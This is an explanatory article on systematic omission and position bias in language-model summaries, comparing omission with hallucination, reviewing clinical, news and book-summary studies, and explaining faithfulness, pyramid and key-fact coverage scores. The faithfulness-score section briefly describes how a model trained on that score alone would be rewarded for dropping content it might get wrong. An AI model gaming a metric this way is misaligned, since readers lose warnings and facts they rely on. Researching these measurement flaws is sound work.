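# Systematic omission and position bias in language-model summaries

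## What a summary leaves out, and when leaving it out is uneven

Automatic text summarization uses software to produce a shorter version of one or more texts. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) describes the task as distilling the most important information in a source for a particular user and purpose, and dates the first systems to the 1950s. The field now relies mainly on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. People use them to condense news, meeting transcripts, hospital records, product reviews and citizens' comments to public bodies.

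Every summary leaves out part of its source, usually most of it. Omission is systematic when a model leaves out one kind of content more often than others, such as the middle of a long report or opinions that few contributors hold. One cause is position bias, a tendency to select content based on its position in the input rather than its meaning.

### How a language model writes a summary

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, spaces or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, an English token averages about four characters, so 1,500 words come to roughly 2,000 tokens. The source's tokens enter the model's context window together with those of the instruction, which can be as short as "Summarize the above conversation". Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the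 text a model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory.

The size of a model's context window limits what its summary can contain. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) used six models with windows of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Some of their sources were longer than that, and the models never received the excess text. Windows have since grown. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, or about 2,500 pages at the company's rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. Few sources exceed that length, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, so a passage can fit in the window and still have little effect on the summary.

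The model then generates the summary one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the source and the part of the summary that already exists; the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a source X and a summary S of n tokens, the probability of the whole summary is the product of these steps:

P(S | X) = P(s₁ | X) × P(s₂ | X, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | X, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

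This procedure doesn't require the model to go through the source's facts and decide whether to keep each one. A fact is missing from the summary because the model generated other tokens at every point where the fact could have appeared. Reasoning models first generate intermediate tokens, which OpenAI notes the user may never see. These may include a list of points to cover, but the product above still has no term for completeness.

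Older systems explicitly chose what to include. An extractive summarizer labels each sentence of the source 1 for "include" or 0 for "ignore", then copies the sentences labeled 1, so the omitted material is the list of sentences labeled 0. Language models normally write abstractive summaries, which use new sentences, and this makes omissions harder to find. An abstractive summary may merge three sentences into one, keep a sentence's main clause but drop its condition, or express a point in words that appear nowhere in the source. Ravaut and colleagues point out that such rephrasing and compression make it hard to match a fact in the summary to its place in the source. For the same reason, it is hard to establish that a fact is missing from the summary.

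### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers have studied omission in several kinds of source, and what can go missing differs between them. Some sources are single long documents, such as news articles, scientific papers, government reports and hospital records. Hospital records can be very long. The notes from 5,000 admissions in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) contain 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission.

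Multi-document summarization produces one summary from several texts. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, grouped news articles by event and kept only the events that left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets had all covered, so that a summary could favour one side's account over another's. Experimenters can also shuffle separate articles without making the input incoherent, which they cannot do with the paragraphs of a single report.

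In dialogues, important content is scattered across many turns and speakers. For *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,800 conversations, ranging from everyday chats averaging 215 tokens to meetings with about eight speakers and more than 10,000 tokens.

When a model summarizes a collection of opinions, such as reviews, social media posts or submissions to a public consultation, an omission can remove a person's or a group's view as well as a fact. The other tasks mostly do not have this problem. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, propose using language models to summarize and cluster thousands of contributions to democratic debates, work that now takes teams of trained facilitators. They add that preserving minority perspectives is difficult.

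### Leaving out, omission errors and systematic omission

A survey by Zhang and colleagues reprints a news article that shows how three senses of "leaving out" differ. The eleven-sentence article reports that the high-wire performer Nik Wallenda will walk on top of a turning 400-foot observation wheel in Orlando on April 29. It also gives the wheel's public opening date, lists some of his earlier walks and ends with the death of his great-grandfather Karl, who fell at 73. The survey includes an extractive summary of the article, an abstractive summary and a reference summary, which is a human-written summary that researchers compare with machine output.

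None of the three gives the opening date. Few readers would call that a mistake, since eleven sentences do not fit into three or four. Leaving out in this plain sense is what a summary is for, and human experts do it on a large scale. When Lin and colleagues compared hospital notes with the accounts of each stay that the clinicians themselves had written, 63.5 percent of the sentences in the notes supported nothing in those accounts, and only 5.9 percent appeared there directly. (A language model assigned these labels, and its agreement with human clinicians was moderate.)

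By contrast, only the reference summary mentions Karl Wallenda's death. An omission error is the absence of content that a stated standard requires. If the standard is that a summary should contain what the reference contains, the other two summaries have both made one. But the reference summary says only that Nik Wallenda will stage his next stunt on April 29, and never mentions the wheel. If the standard is that a reader should learn what the stunt is, the human writer made the omission error and the other two summaries pass.

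Lin and colleagues build this dependence on a standard into their definition. They count a source sentence as an omission if it is salient, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and the summary does not cover it. People disagree about both salience and coverage, so any count of omissions is affected by those disagreements. For coverage, two clinicians labelled how far a written summary reflected each of 300 sentences, and their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For salience, Zhou and colleagues had experts decide whether doubtful facts from conversations were important enough to count, and agreement was 0.60. These were hard cases, which a model had already proposed and then rejected, so agreement on obvious facts may well be higher.

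Systematic omission is a pattern across many summaries, so a single example can't establish it. Both the extractive and the abstractive summary leave out Karl's death, which the article reports in its last sentence, but this isn't enough to show a bias against endings. The last sentence is also the only one mainly about someone other than the article's subject, and a summarizer may have dropped it for that reason. The extractive summary also copies the two sentences just before it, so it hardly neglects the end of the article. The omission could easily be chance, since a program that picked three of the eleven sentences at random would miss the last one in eight draws out of eleven.

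To show a pattern, a researcher needs many summaries and a comparison. The researcher can count how often summaries of hundreds of articles include the final sentences, then compare that with how often they include equally important sentences from elsewhere. The researcher can also move a final sentence to the top of its article, summarize again and check whether the summary now includes it. Huang and colleagues' finding that their models consistently underrepresented centrist perspectives describes a pattern across summaries of many events. It does not imply that the summary of any one event was wrong.

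Omission errors and systematic omission can also each occur without the other. Suppose a council publishes a short summary of each of a hundred consultations, and each summary has to leave out some respondents. Leaving tenants out of any one summary may be defensible. If ninety summaries leave them out, the omission is systematic, even if no single summary contains an omission error. A set of summaries can also contain many omission errors that affect all groups equally.

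### What the reader cannot see

A suspicious reader can check a hallucination, a statement in a summary that the source does not support, because it appears on the page. An omission "leaves no output span to verify" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). To find one, the reader would have to go back to the source, which is what people use summaries to avoid.

A summary can therefore be accurate but incomplete. Zhou and colleagues found that the conversation supported 96.4 percent of the individual statements in GPT-5's conversation summaries, while the summaries contained 81.7 percent of the important facts on a prepared list. Checking every sentence of the summaries against the source would turn up few errors but would not reveal that the other 18.3 percent of those facts were missing.

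Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, give the example of a product review that opens with praise and closes with criticism. A summary that uses only the opening can be accurate and still make the product look better than the reviewer found it. In their experiment, four models (GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini) summarized 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and another model classified the tone of each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's tone differed from the source's in 21.86 percent of cases on average.

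That figure is weaker evidence about omission than it may look, because a change of tone can come from rewording as well as from dropping a passage, and some of the changes may be classifier errors. Alessa and colleagues also measured only changes in the texts, not how much those changes affect readers' judgment. They assume, reasonably, that people who see the altered text will decide differently, based on earlier psychological research on framing.

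The harm an omission can do depends on who relies on the summary. In a hospital, Lin and colleagues note, a missing fact can disrupt the handover of a patient or delay care. In a public consultation, an official who reads only the summary cannot weigh an objection it omits. Some summaries are also made without a request. When a long chat approaches the limit of the context window, Anthropic's software has Claude summarize the earlier messages to make room for new ones. The company keeps the full history, so the model can still refer to it, but the conversation continues from the summary.

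### A pattern does not show intent

Quite different causes can produce the same regular omission, so the pattern alone does not show that somebody wanted the content left out.

Training data is one cause of position bias. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites an experiment on summarizers that predate large language models. A system that knew only each sentence's position scored 40.08 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, while the full system, which could also use the words, scored 41.31. A program that learns from such examples can do nearly as well by favouring certain positions as by weighing content, without being told to. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) traces uneven use of multiple documents partly to training examples in which the order of the documents carried information. The model's architecture is another cause.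 In Vicuna-7B, a tilt towards the end of the input remained after retraining because of the way the model encodes the distance between tokens.

The prompt also affects what a summary leaves out. Huang and colleagues tried several instructions that asked for fair or balanced summaries, and the effect varied strongly from one model to another. A well-meant instruction can therefore change whose account the summary includes, in ways its writer did not foresee. Someone could also tell a model to leave certain things out.

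If a shop's summaries regularly leave out complaints that come at the end of reviews, the model may be underusing the ends of reviews, its training may have favoured a pleasant tone, or the shop may have written "do not mention complaints" into the prompt. The summaries could look identical in all three cases. An experimenter can narrow the possibilities by moving the complaints to the start of each review. If the complaints now appear in the summaries, position contributed to the omission. If they are still missing, position alone does not explain it, and the experimenter would have to see the prompt to tell whether training or a hidden instruction is responsible.

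### The age of the models

Most experiments on uneven omission used models released between 2023 and 2025. Researchers have run few of these measures on the strongest models of late 2026, and a recent paper may still test older models. In 2026 papers, Karkehabadi and colleagues used open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Falcon, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and Huang and colleagues used Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In the study by Lin and colleagues, clinicians reviewed summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

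*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human judges preferred human-written summaries to the models' in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries as more informative, although they found the prose of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. So newer models still lose content that people value, but ratings of overall informativeness do not measure whether the losses fall on particular positions or groups.

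Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the answer to a question in one of twenty documents and moved that document through the input. For English questions, accuracy varied with position by at most 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In Arabic, the gap for DeepSeek-V4 was 6.2 points. These results are encouraging for question answering but may not carry over to summarization. Unlike a question, a request for a summary doesn't specify what to look for, so the model has to decide which documents matter.

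Older results may overstate how much current models leave out. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, kept 71.7 percent of the important facts, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not, kept 60.1 percent. But stronger models may not omit information more evenly. Huang and colleagues found that mid-sized models often represented political viewpoints more fairly than the largest models of the same family.

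## Omission errors and hallucinations

A summary with a hallucination includes content that the source does not support, while one with an omission error leaves out content that it should contain. To find hallucinations, a checker searches the source for support for each sentence of the summary. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the source and look in the summary for the content that should be there.

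Any unsupported statement in a summary is a hallucination, however trivial, whereas a missing statement is an error only if it mattered. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), which deals with instructions for patients leaving hospital, requires in its definition that the missing information was "necessary for safe and effective patient care".

### Why a faithfulness score misses omissions

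Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, had a language model go through a summary and label each sentence either as correct or as containing one of several kinds of factual error. They then computed a score:

Faithfulness = summary sentences without an error ÷ all summary sentences

The score divides the number of correct sentences in the summary by the total number of sentences in the summary, so omissions don't lower it. For example, a leaflet might make four points: the tablets lower blood pressure, patients take one each morning, the effect appears within two weeks, and nobody should take them during pregnancy. A summary that gives each point a correct sentence scores 4/4, or 100 percent. A summary that leaves out the pregnancy warning scores 3/3, and one that says only that the tablets lower blood pressure scores 1/1, which are also 100 percent.

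Deleting a sentence can raise the score. If the summary includes the warning but garbles it, the score is 75 percent, and removing the garbled sentence raises it to 100 percent. Training a model on this score alone would reward it for leaving out anything it might get wrong. For this reason, Song and colleagues add a separate completeness score, the share of listed key facts that appear in the summary, which falls to 75 percent when the warning is left out.

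Human evaluations can also miss omissions. For *Trial Files* (2026), a project that uses a language model to summarize clinical trials, one annotator compared 30 summaries with the published abstracts on seven points, such as sample size and patient population. The annotator counted a point as a hallucination if it differed from the abstract, but could mark it "NA" if the summary left it out. Only a separate accuracy check required each point to be both present and correct.

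### When the summary keeps a statement but drops part of it

The examples so far involve whole statements. Omission and hallucination are harder to tell apart when a summary keeps a statement but drops a condition, limit or number from it. The invented cases below show four ways this can happen.

| What is missing | Source | Summary | Does the source support the summary? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
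| A condition | Continue the tablets if the rash clears. | Continue the tablets. | No | Hallucination and omission error |
| "In mice" | The drug shrank tumours in mice. | The drug shrank tumours. | Yes, but readers will think of people | Omission error |
| A dissent | Seven of nine panel members backed approval; two warned of liver damage. | The panel backed approval. | Yes | Omission error, if the reader needs to know the risk |
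| A denominator | Three of 4,000 patients had a seizure. | Three patients had a seizure. | Yes | Omission error |

In the first case, the source contains no instruction to continue regardless of what happens, so the shortened instruction is unsupported. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a real case of this kind from a trial of an AI scribe, software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit. The draft note said to take a medicine for one month, but the doctor had made continuing it conditional. The reviewing physician rated the danger at 2 on a scale from 0 to 5.

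Whether a summary stays true without "in mice" depends on the kind of sentence. If a drug shrank tumours in mice, "The drug shrank tumours" is literally true. This does not hold for negative or general statements. "The drug did not damage the liver in mice" does not support "The drug did not damage the liver", because human livers may react differently. The tumour result also does not support "The drug shrinks tumours", which readers will take as a claim about patients. Either unsupported claim would be a hallucination as well as an omission error.

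The shortened sentences about the panel and the seizures are true, but both can mislead. An official who reads only that the panel backed approval has no reason to ask about liver problems. "Three patients had a seizure" sounds alarming for a trial of 4,000 patients, but reassuring to a reader who imagines a much larger trial.

By convention, the table classes a statement as a hallucination if the source does not support its literal meaning, and as an omission error if it is true but misleading. People disagree about this for good reasons. Someone who counts what a sentence implies will call the missing "in mice" a hallucination. Someone who wants to repair the summarizer may call the missing condition an omission, because the fault lies in what the model removed. Two checkers are more likely to agree if they use the literal test, but it labels some dangerous sentences "faithful".

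Substitutions cause a similar problem because they insert a wrong word and omit the right one. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that listed the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the cardiology note listed it as severe. Kahl and colleagues class this as a hallucination, while *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (2026) has a third class, contradiction, for conflicts between the record and the summary.

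Published error rates depend partly on what each study counts as a hallucination. According to *Beyond human ears* (2025), some studies of AI scribes count only factual inaccuracies, while others also count omissions. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) gives a range of 1.47 to 61.6 percent for reported hallucination rates in medical summarization. The studies also differ in models and tasks, but readers cannot compare two rates without knowing what each study counted.

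### Dropped qualifiers in science summaries

Summaries of research often omit the limits of the findings. For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The oldest were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and the newest included ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Most of the summaries covered 200 abstracts from science and medical journals; the rest covered 100 full medical articles.

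They called a conclusion broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if it contained a broad conclusion and its source did not. One source reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, in a sentence that omitted the dose and the 26-week period.

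When ChatGPT-4o summarized 100 medical abstracts, it broadened the conclusions of 48 and narrowed those of 3. It had more chances to broaden, since only 20 abstracts had broad conclusions to start with, but it still broadened 60% of the other 80 and narrowed only 15% of those 20. Peters and Chin-Yee did not compare the loss of limits on conclusions with the loss of other, equally important details, so the result doesn't show that the model drops limits more often than those details.

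Human-written summaries suggest that shortening a text need not broaden its conclusions. Medical experts had summarized the 100 full articles for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. However, the three Claude models' summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly in breadth from the abstracts.

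These figures measure departures from the source, some of which are harmless. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as an overgeneralization, though many readers would notice no difference. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims. They describe the cause as an omission, since models leave out details that limit a conclusion, and call the result a subtle form of hallucination. Under the convention above, both labels can apply to the same sentence.

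### Is a faithful summary safe to rely on?

If a check finds no unsupported statements, it is tempting to act on the summary without opening the source. The reasoning behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. The source is correct.
2. The source supports every statement in the summary.
3. So every statement in the summary is correct.
4. A reader who believes only correct statements will make the decision they would have made after reading the source.
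5. So it is safe to decide on the basis of the summary alone.

The first premise is about the source, so we can assume it is true. A faithfulness check is supposed to establish the second. Such checks make mistakes, but if this one made none, the third step follows.

The fourth premise is false. A pregnant woman who reads the three-sentence summary of the leaflet learns three correct things but not the warning about pregnancy, so she takes the tablets. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable omission in a hospital. A GPT-4 summary left out that staff had activated a "code stroke", the emergency response to a suspected stroke. A senior physician judged that this omission could lead to permanent harm, which correct sentences elsewhere in the summary would not prevent.

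When a summary omits a warning, readers have no sign that they need to check the source. This weakens a possible defence of the argument, that no sensible reader takes a summary to be complete and anyone with an important decision to make will consult the source. Readers also draw conclusions from what a summary doesn't mention. If a discharge summary mentions no allergies, a doctor may reasonably conclude that the patient has none, which can be false even though no sentence in the summary states it.

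The argument also needs the premise that the summary contains everything in the source that would change the reader's decision. A faithfulness check does not test this premise, and whether it holds depends on the reader. Kahl and colleagues suspect that their tool missed some information because it used one fixed prompt for emergency physicians and primary care physicians, who look for different things in a patient's record. Without this premise, faithfulness supports only the conclusion that a reader may believe what the summary states.

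### Faithfulness and omissions in book summaries

In *FABLES*, an early study of book-length summaries, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) found that some models are better at avoiding one of these errors than the other. The judges had to know the books well, and paying people to read long novels would have cost too much, so the team hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. The 26 books were all fiction published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

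The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, and five models summarized each one in about 600 tokens. If a book was too long for one pass, the model summarized it in chunks and then merged the summaries. GPT-4 split the final summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers checked each claim against the book. The readers also commented on each summary as a whole, and Kim and colleagues sorted the complaints in those comments by type.

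Claude 3 Opus did best on both faithfulness and omissions. The readers rated 91 percent of its claims faithful and complained of missing important information in 52 percent of its summaries. The other models ranked differently on the two measures. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were equally faithful, at 78 percent of claims, but readers complained of omissions in 65 percent of GPT-4's summaries and 81 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's. Mixtral was the least faithful of the five models, at 69 percent, but its omission rate was the same as GPT-4's.

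The omissions fell into five categories: characters, events, details, relationships and themes. Events were missing from 33 to 65 percent of summaries, depending on the model, and significant details from 17 to 39 percent. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in 23 percent of their summaries. The true figures are probably higher, because the readers did not list every omission.

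Kim and colleagues also noticed that two models gave too much space to the ends of books at the expense of the beginnings. This affected at least 20 percent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 7.7 percent of those by GPT-4 Turbo. Each model summarized about 25 books, so these figures represent roughly five books and two books, and the difference could be due to chance. Both models received text in chunks of at least 100,000 tokens, long enough to hold many of the books whole, while the others received about 2,000 tokens at a time. Kim and colleagues therefore suspected a weakness in processing long inputs. Their data cannot confirm this, because they did not move content to test whether its position mattered, and the ending of a novel often does deserve more space than its opening.

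### Both errors in clinical notes

Clinical notes provide the best evidence on how often the two errors occur together, because doctors can judge both what is wrong and what is missing. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts. Two doctors reviewed each of the 450 resulting notes, checking the note's sentences against the transcript and the transcript's sentences against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The authors all worked for Tortus AI, and some of the prompts came from the company's product.

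Williams and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 summarize the notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, and two trainee emergency physicians checked each summary. Taylor and colleagues asked doctors at the University of California, Davis, to assess AI-drafted notes of their own consultations, so each doctor could compare the draft with what they remembered. Kahl and colleagues collected free-text comments from ten physicians who used GPT-4 to summarize patient records. Two of these papers appeared in 2026 but report on tools that doctors tried in the summer of 2024.

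| Study | What the figures count | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 only | Summaries with at least one error | 47 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with the error | 64 of 356 (18%) | 41 of 356 (11.5%) |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comments on 147 summaries | 46 | 5 |

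Omissions outnumber hallucinations in every row, but by very different margins. The two percentages from Asgari and colleagues have different denominators, since transcripts are much longer than notes. Dividing both counts by the number of notes instead gives 3.8 omitted transcript sentences and 0.4 hallucinated sentences per note, a ratio of about nine to one. That probably exaggerates the gap, because one point in a conversation can take several sentences. The comments in Kahl and colleagues' study may understate omissions, since the physicians could easily have missed some.

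Omissions are not the most common error in every task. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe with access to video documented simulated medication histories and made errors in 46 of 2,160 data points, of which 36 were incorrect and 10 were missing. A medication history has a set list of items to record, such as the name, strength and dose of each drug. The task therefore required less selection of what to include, which may explain the difference.

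The studies disagree about which error is more dangerous. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They found that 44 percent of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7 percent of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. Taylor and colleagues also found a higher share of serious errors among hallucinations, but the totals were close, with nine hallucinations and seven omissions in the top two grades of severity.

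In Williams and colleagues' study the order was reversed, with GPT-4's omissions averaging 0.67 for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7 and its hallucinations averaging 0.42. One physician gave all the scores, and the difference is small compared with the spread within each group. The hospital had also removed identifying details from the notes, and many of the hallucinations (15 cases) were text that GPT-4 invented to fill those gaps. This would not happen with an intact record.

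### Does reducing one error raise the other?

Shortening a summary is likely to reduce hallucinations but increase omissions, because each statement cut is one fewer that could be wrong, but cutting it may leave out something important.

Length seems to affect completeness. In a Dutch hospital, model-written discharge summaries averaged 124 words and physicians' summaries 204. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), the models' summaries scored lower for completeness and higher for conciseness, with no significant difference in correctness. The median total scores were identical, so someone who looked only at the total would miss the loss of content.

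Asgari and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they counted both omissions and hallucinations each time they changed the prompt or the procedure. Adding new style instructions to the original prompt produced a trade-off, with fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. In other comparisons, the two errors rose or fell together. When the model had to extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, hallucinations rose from 9 to 54 and omissions from 138 to 235 across 25 notes. Successive improvements to a prompt for structured notes reduced omissions from 191 to 54 and eliminated the major ones, while hallucinations went from 4 to 3. With so few hallucinations and only 25 transcripts, small changes mean little, but the large drop in omissions came with no visible increase in hallucinations.

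A better model can also reduce both omissions and hallucinations. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-4's emergency summaries were much shorter than GPT-3.5-turbo's (a median of 235 words against 370), but fewer of them contained hallucinations (42 against 64) and slightly fewer contained omissions (47 against 50).

Asking for accuracy does not reliably produce such an improvement. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled compared with a plain request for a summary. For the 100 medical abstracts, the number of DeepSeek summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 46 to 87, while the number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee did not count ordinary hallucinations, so the instruction may have prevented some invented facts while making most of the models omit more of the limits on the findings.

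## How coverage is scored

A coverage score measures how much of a source's important content appears in a summary. Like any count of omissions, it depends on a standard for what counts as important. Scoring methods differ mainly in where that standard comes from, but also in how they check whether the summary includes that content.

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Four people each write a short summary of a long report about a bridge, and a language model writes a fifth. The model's summary reads: "The council will close Mill Bridge on 3 March for six months. Engineers found cracks in one of its supports. The repairs will cost £2 million. The bridge opened in 1931."

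| Fact in the report | Human summaries that mention it | In the model's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| The council will close Mill Bridge. | 4 | Yes |
| The closure starts on 3 March. | 4 | Yes |
| It will last six months. | 3 | Yes |
| Engineers found cracks in a support. | 3 | Yes |
| Pedestrians can still cross. | 3 | No |
| Buses will take another route. | 2 | No |
| The repairs will cost £2 million. | 1 | Yes |
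| Shop owners object to the closure. | 1 | No |

### Whose priorities the standard contains

The pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, takes its standard from agreement among human summarizers. Annotators split several human summaries of one source into small units of meaning, and each unit's weight is the number of summaries that express it. Usually a few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the method its name. The score compares a summary with the best one that could be made from the same number of units:

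Pyramid score = total weight of the summary's units ÷ highest total weight possible with that many units

The model's summary contains five units from the table, whose weights (4, 4, 3, 3 and 1) add up to 15. Its sixth unit, the opening in 1931, appears in none of the human summaries, so it has a weight of 0 but still counts as a unit. The six heaviest units in the table add up to 19, so the score is 15/19, or 0.79. The model lost points because it included the cost and the opening date but left out pedestrian access and the new bus route, which more people mentioned.

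Under this standard, content scores higher when more summarizers chose it. The shop owners' objection has a weight of 1, and a six-unit summary can get full marks without it. If the summarizers share a bad habit, such as skimming the end of long reports, the weights will reflect it. The method is also labour-intensive because it needs several human summaries of every source. Later work dropped the weights and used atomic content units, which are statements too small to split further. Annotators write out the units in a single reference summary and count how many of them a new summary contains.

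The key facts in FineSurE are similar to these units. Song and colleagues define a key fact as a concise sentence that conveys one piece of information and names at most two or three entities. By default, people write the list of key facts, because they know what matters in their field, such as symptoms and treatment in a medical consultation or the customer's problem in a sales call. If there is no human list, GPT-4 produces one from a reference summary, not from the source, so the list still reflects the priorities of the person who wrote the reference. If that person left out the shop owners, the list will too, and a summary that omits them can score 100 percent.

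A missing fact can also be judged by its effect on a later decision. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, applied this idea to summaries of conversations between patients and doctors. Each summary is the patient-history section of a clinical note, which doctors use to work out possible diagnoses. GPT-4 extracts the facts from the conversation, lists up to ten possible diagnoses and rates each fact's importance to them as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).

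Those ratings could undervalue a fact that points only to an unlikely illness. For example, a patient's fondness for iceberg lettuce is normally irrelevant, but it could be the only sign of a *Listeria* infection. GPT-4 therefore also groups the facts that support or contradict each diagnosis by the bodily process they indicate. A fact in a group of four scores 1/4, and a fact alone in its group scores 1. Each omitted fact receives the highest of its scores, and the summary's penalty is the sum of these scores across all omitted facts. In one case, the summary for a woman with fatigue left out her low haemoglobin (1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and three minor facts (0.1 each), for a total of 1.8.

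Three doctors checked 330 facts and agreed with 80 percent of GPT-4's decisions about whether the summary had omitted them. They agreed with 89.3 percent of its importance ratings, but that figure is probably inflated, because Schumacher and colleagues showed them GPT-4's rating and asked them to change it if they disagreed. The rating standard prioritizes diagnosis. A patient's trouble paying for tablets can make a treatment fail, but it would probably score 0.1 because it has little bearing on what the illness is.

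In OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues define the salience of a sentence in a patient's record as the probability that a clinician would include its content in the summary. They estimate it from summaries of hospital stays that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. Nobody has to list facts or imagine decisions, but the method assumes that clinicians included what they should have. If clinicians habitually leave out a patient's home circumstances, OmitEHR will give those details low salience and won't flag a model that omits them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the old summaries may not contain everything important.

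Human-written notes can be a poor standard for scoring coverage. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 material differences per note. In one collection, 56 percent of all differences, large and small, were facts missing from the note. Fox and colleagues therefore built their own strict standard by listing facts from the transcripts, though they concede that a concise note can legitimately omit some of them.

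They also found that graders need a written standard for judging importance. When two models graded the same details without a rubric, their Cohen's kappa was 0.177, barely above chance. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.662. The two tests used different graders and details, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

The choice of standard affects whether a study can find systematic omission. A standard derived from human summaries can only reveal where a model departs from human habits. If people and models neglect the same content, the score won't reveal the problem. This is one reason scores for fairness across groups are based on the source instead.

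### Counting key facts

FineSurE scores a summary in two separate checks. The first looks for errors in each summary sentence and gives the faithfulness score from the previous section. In the second, a language model receives the list of key facts and the numbered sentences of the summary, but not the source. For each key fact, it answers whether a reader could infer the fact from the summary and, if so, from which sentences. These answers give two more scores:

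Completeness = key facts found in the summary ÷ all key facts

Conciseness = summary sentences that match at least one key fact ÷ all summary sentences

Suppose the eight facts in the table are the key facts for the bridge report, and everything in the model's four-sentence summary is true. Faithfulness is then 4/4, or 100 percent. The summary covers five of the eight facts, so completeness is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. Every sentence except the one about 1931 matches a key fact, so conciseness is 3/4, or 75 percent.

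Completeness weights every key fact equally, so leaving out the cost lowers it by 12.5 points, as would leaving out the closure itself. The score also depends on how finely the list divides the content. If the list combined the closure, its date and its length into one fact, the summary would cover three of six facts, and completeness would fall to 50 percent without any change to the summary. Completeness scores for the same source are therefore comparable only if they use the same list.

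Conciseness is easy to manipulate because it counts sentences regardless of their length. If the model had written "The repairs will cost £2 million, and the bridge opened in 1931", every sentence would match a key fact, and conciseness would rise to 100 percent.

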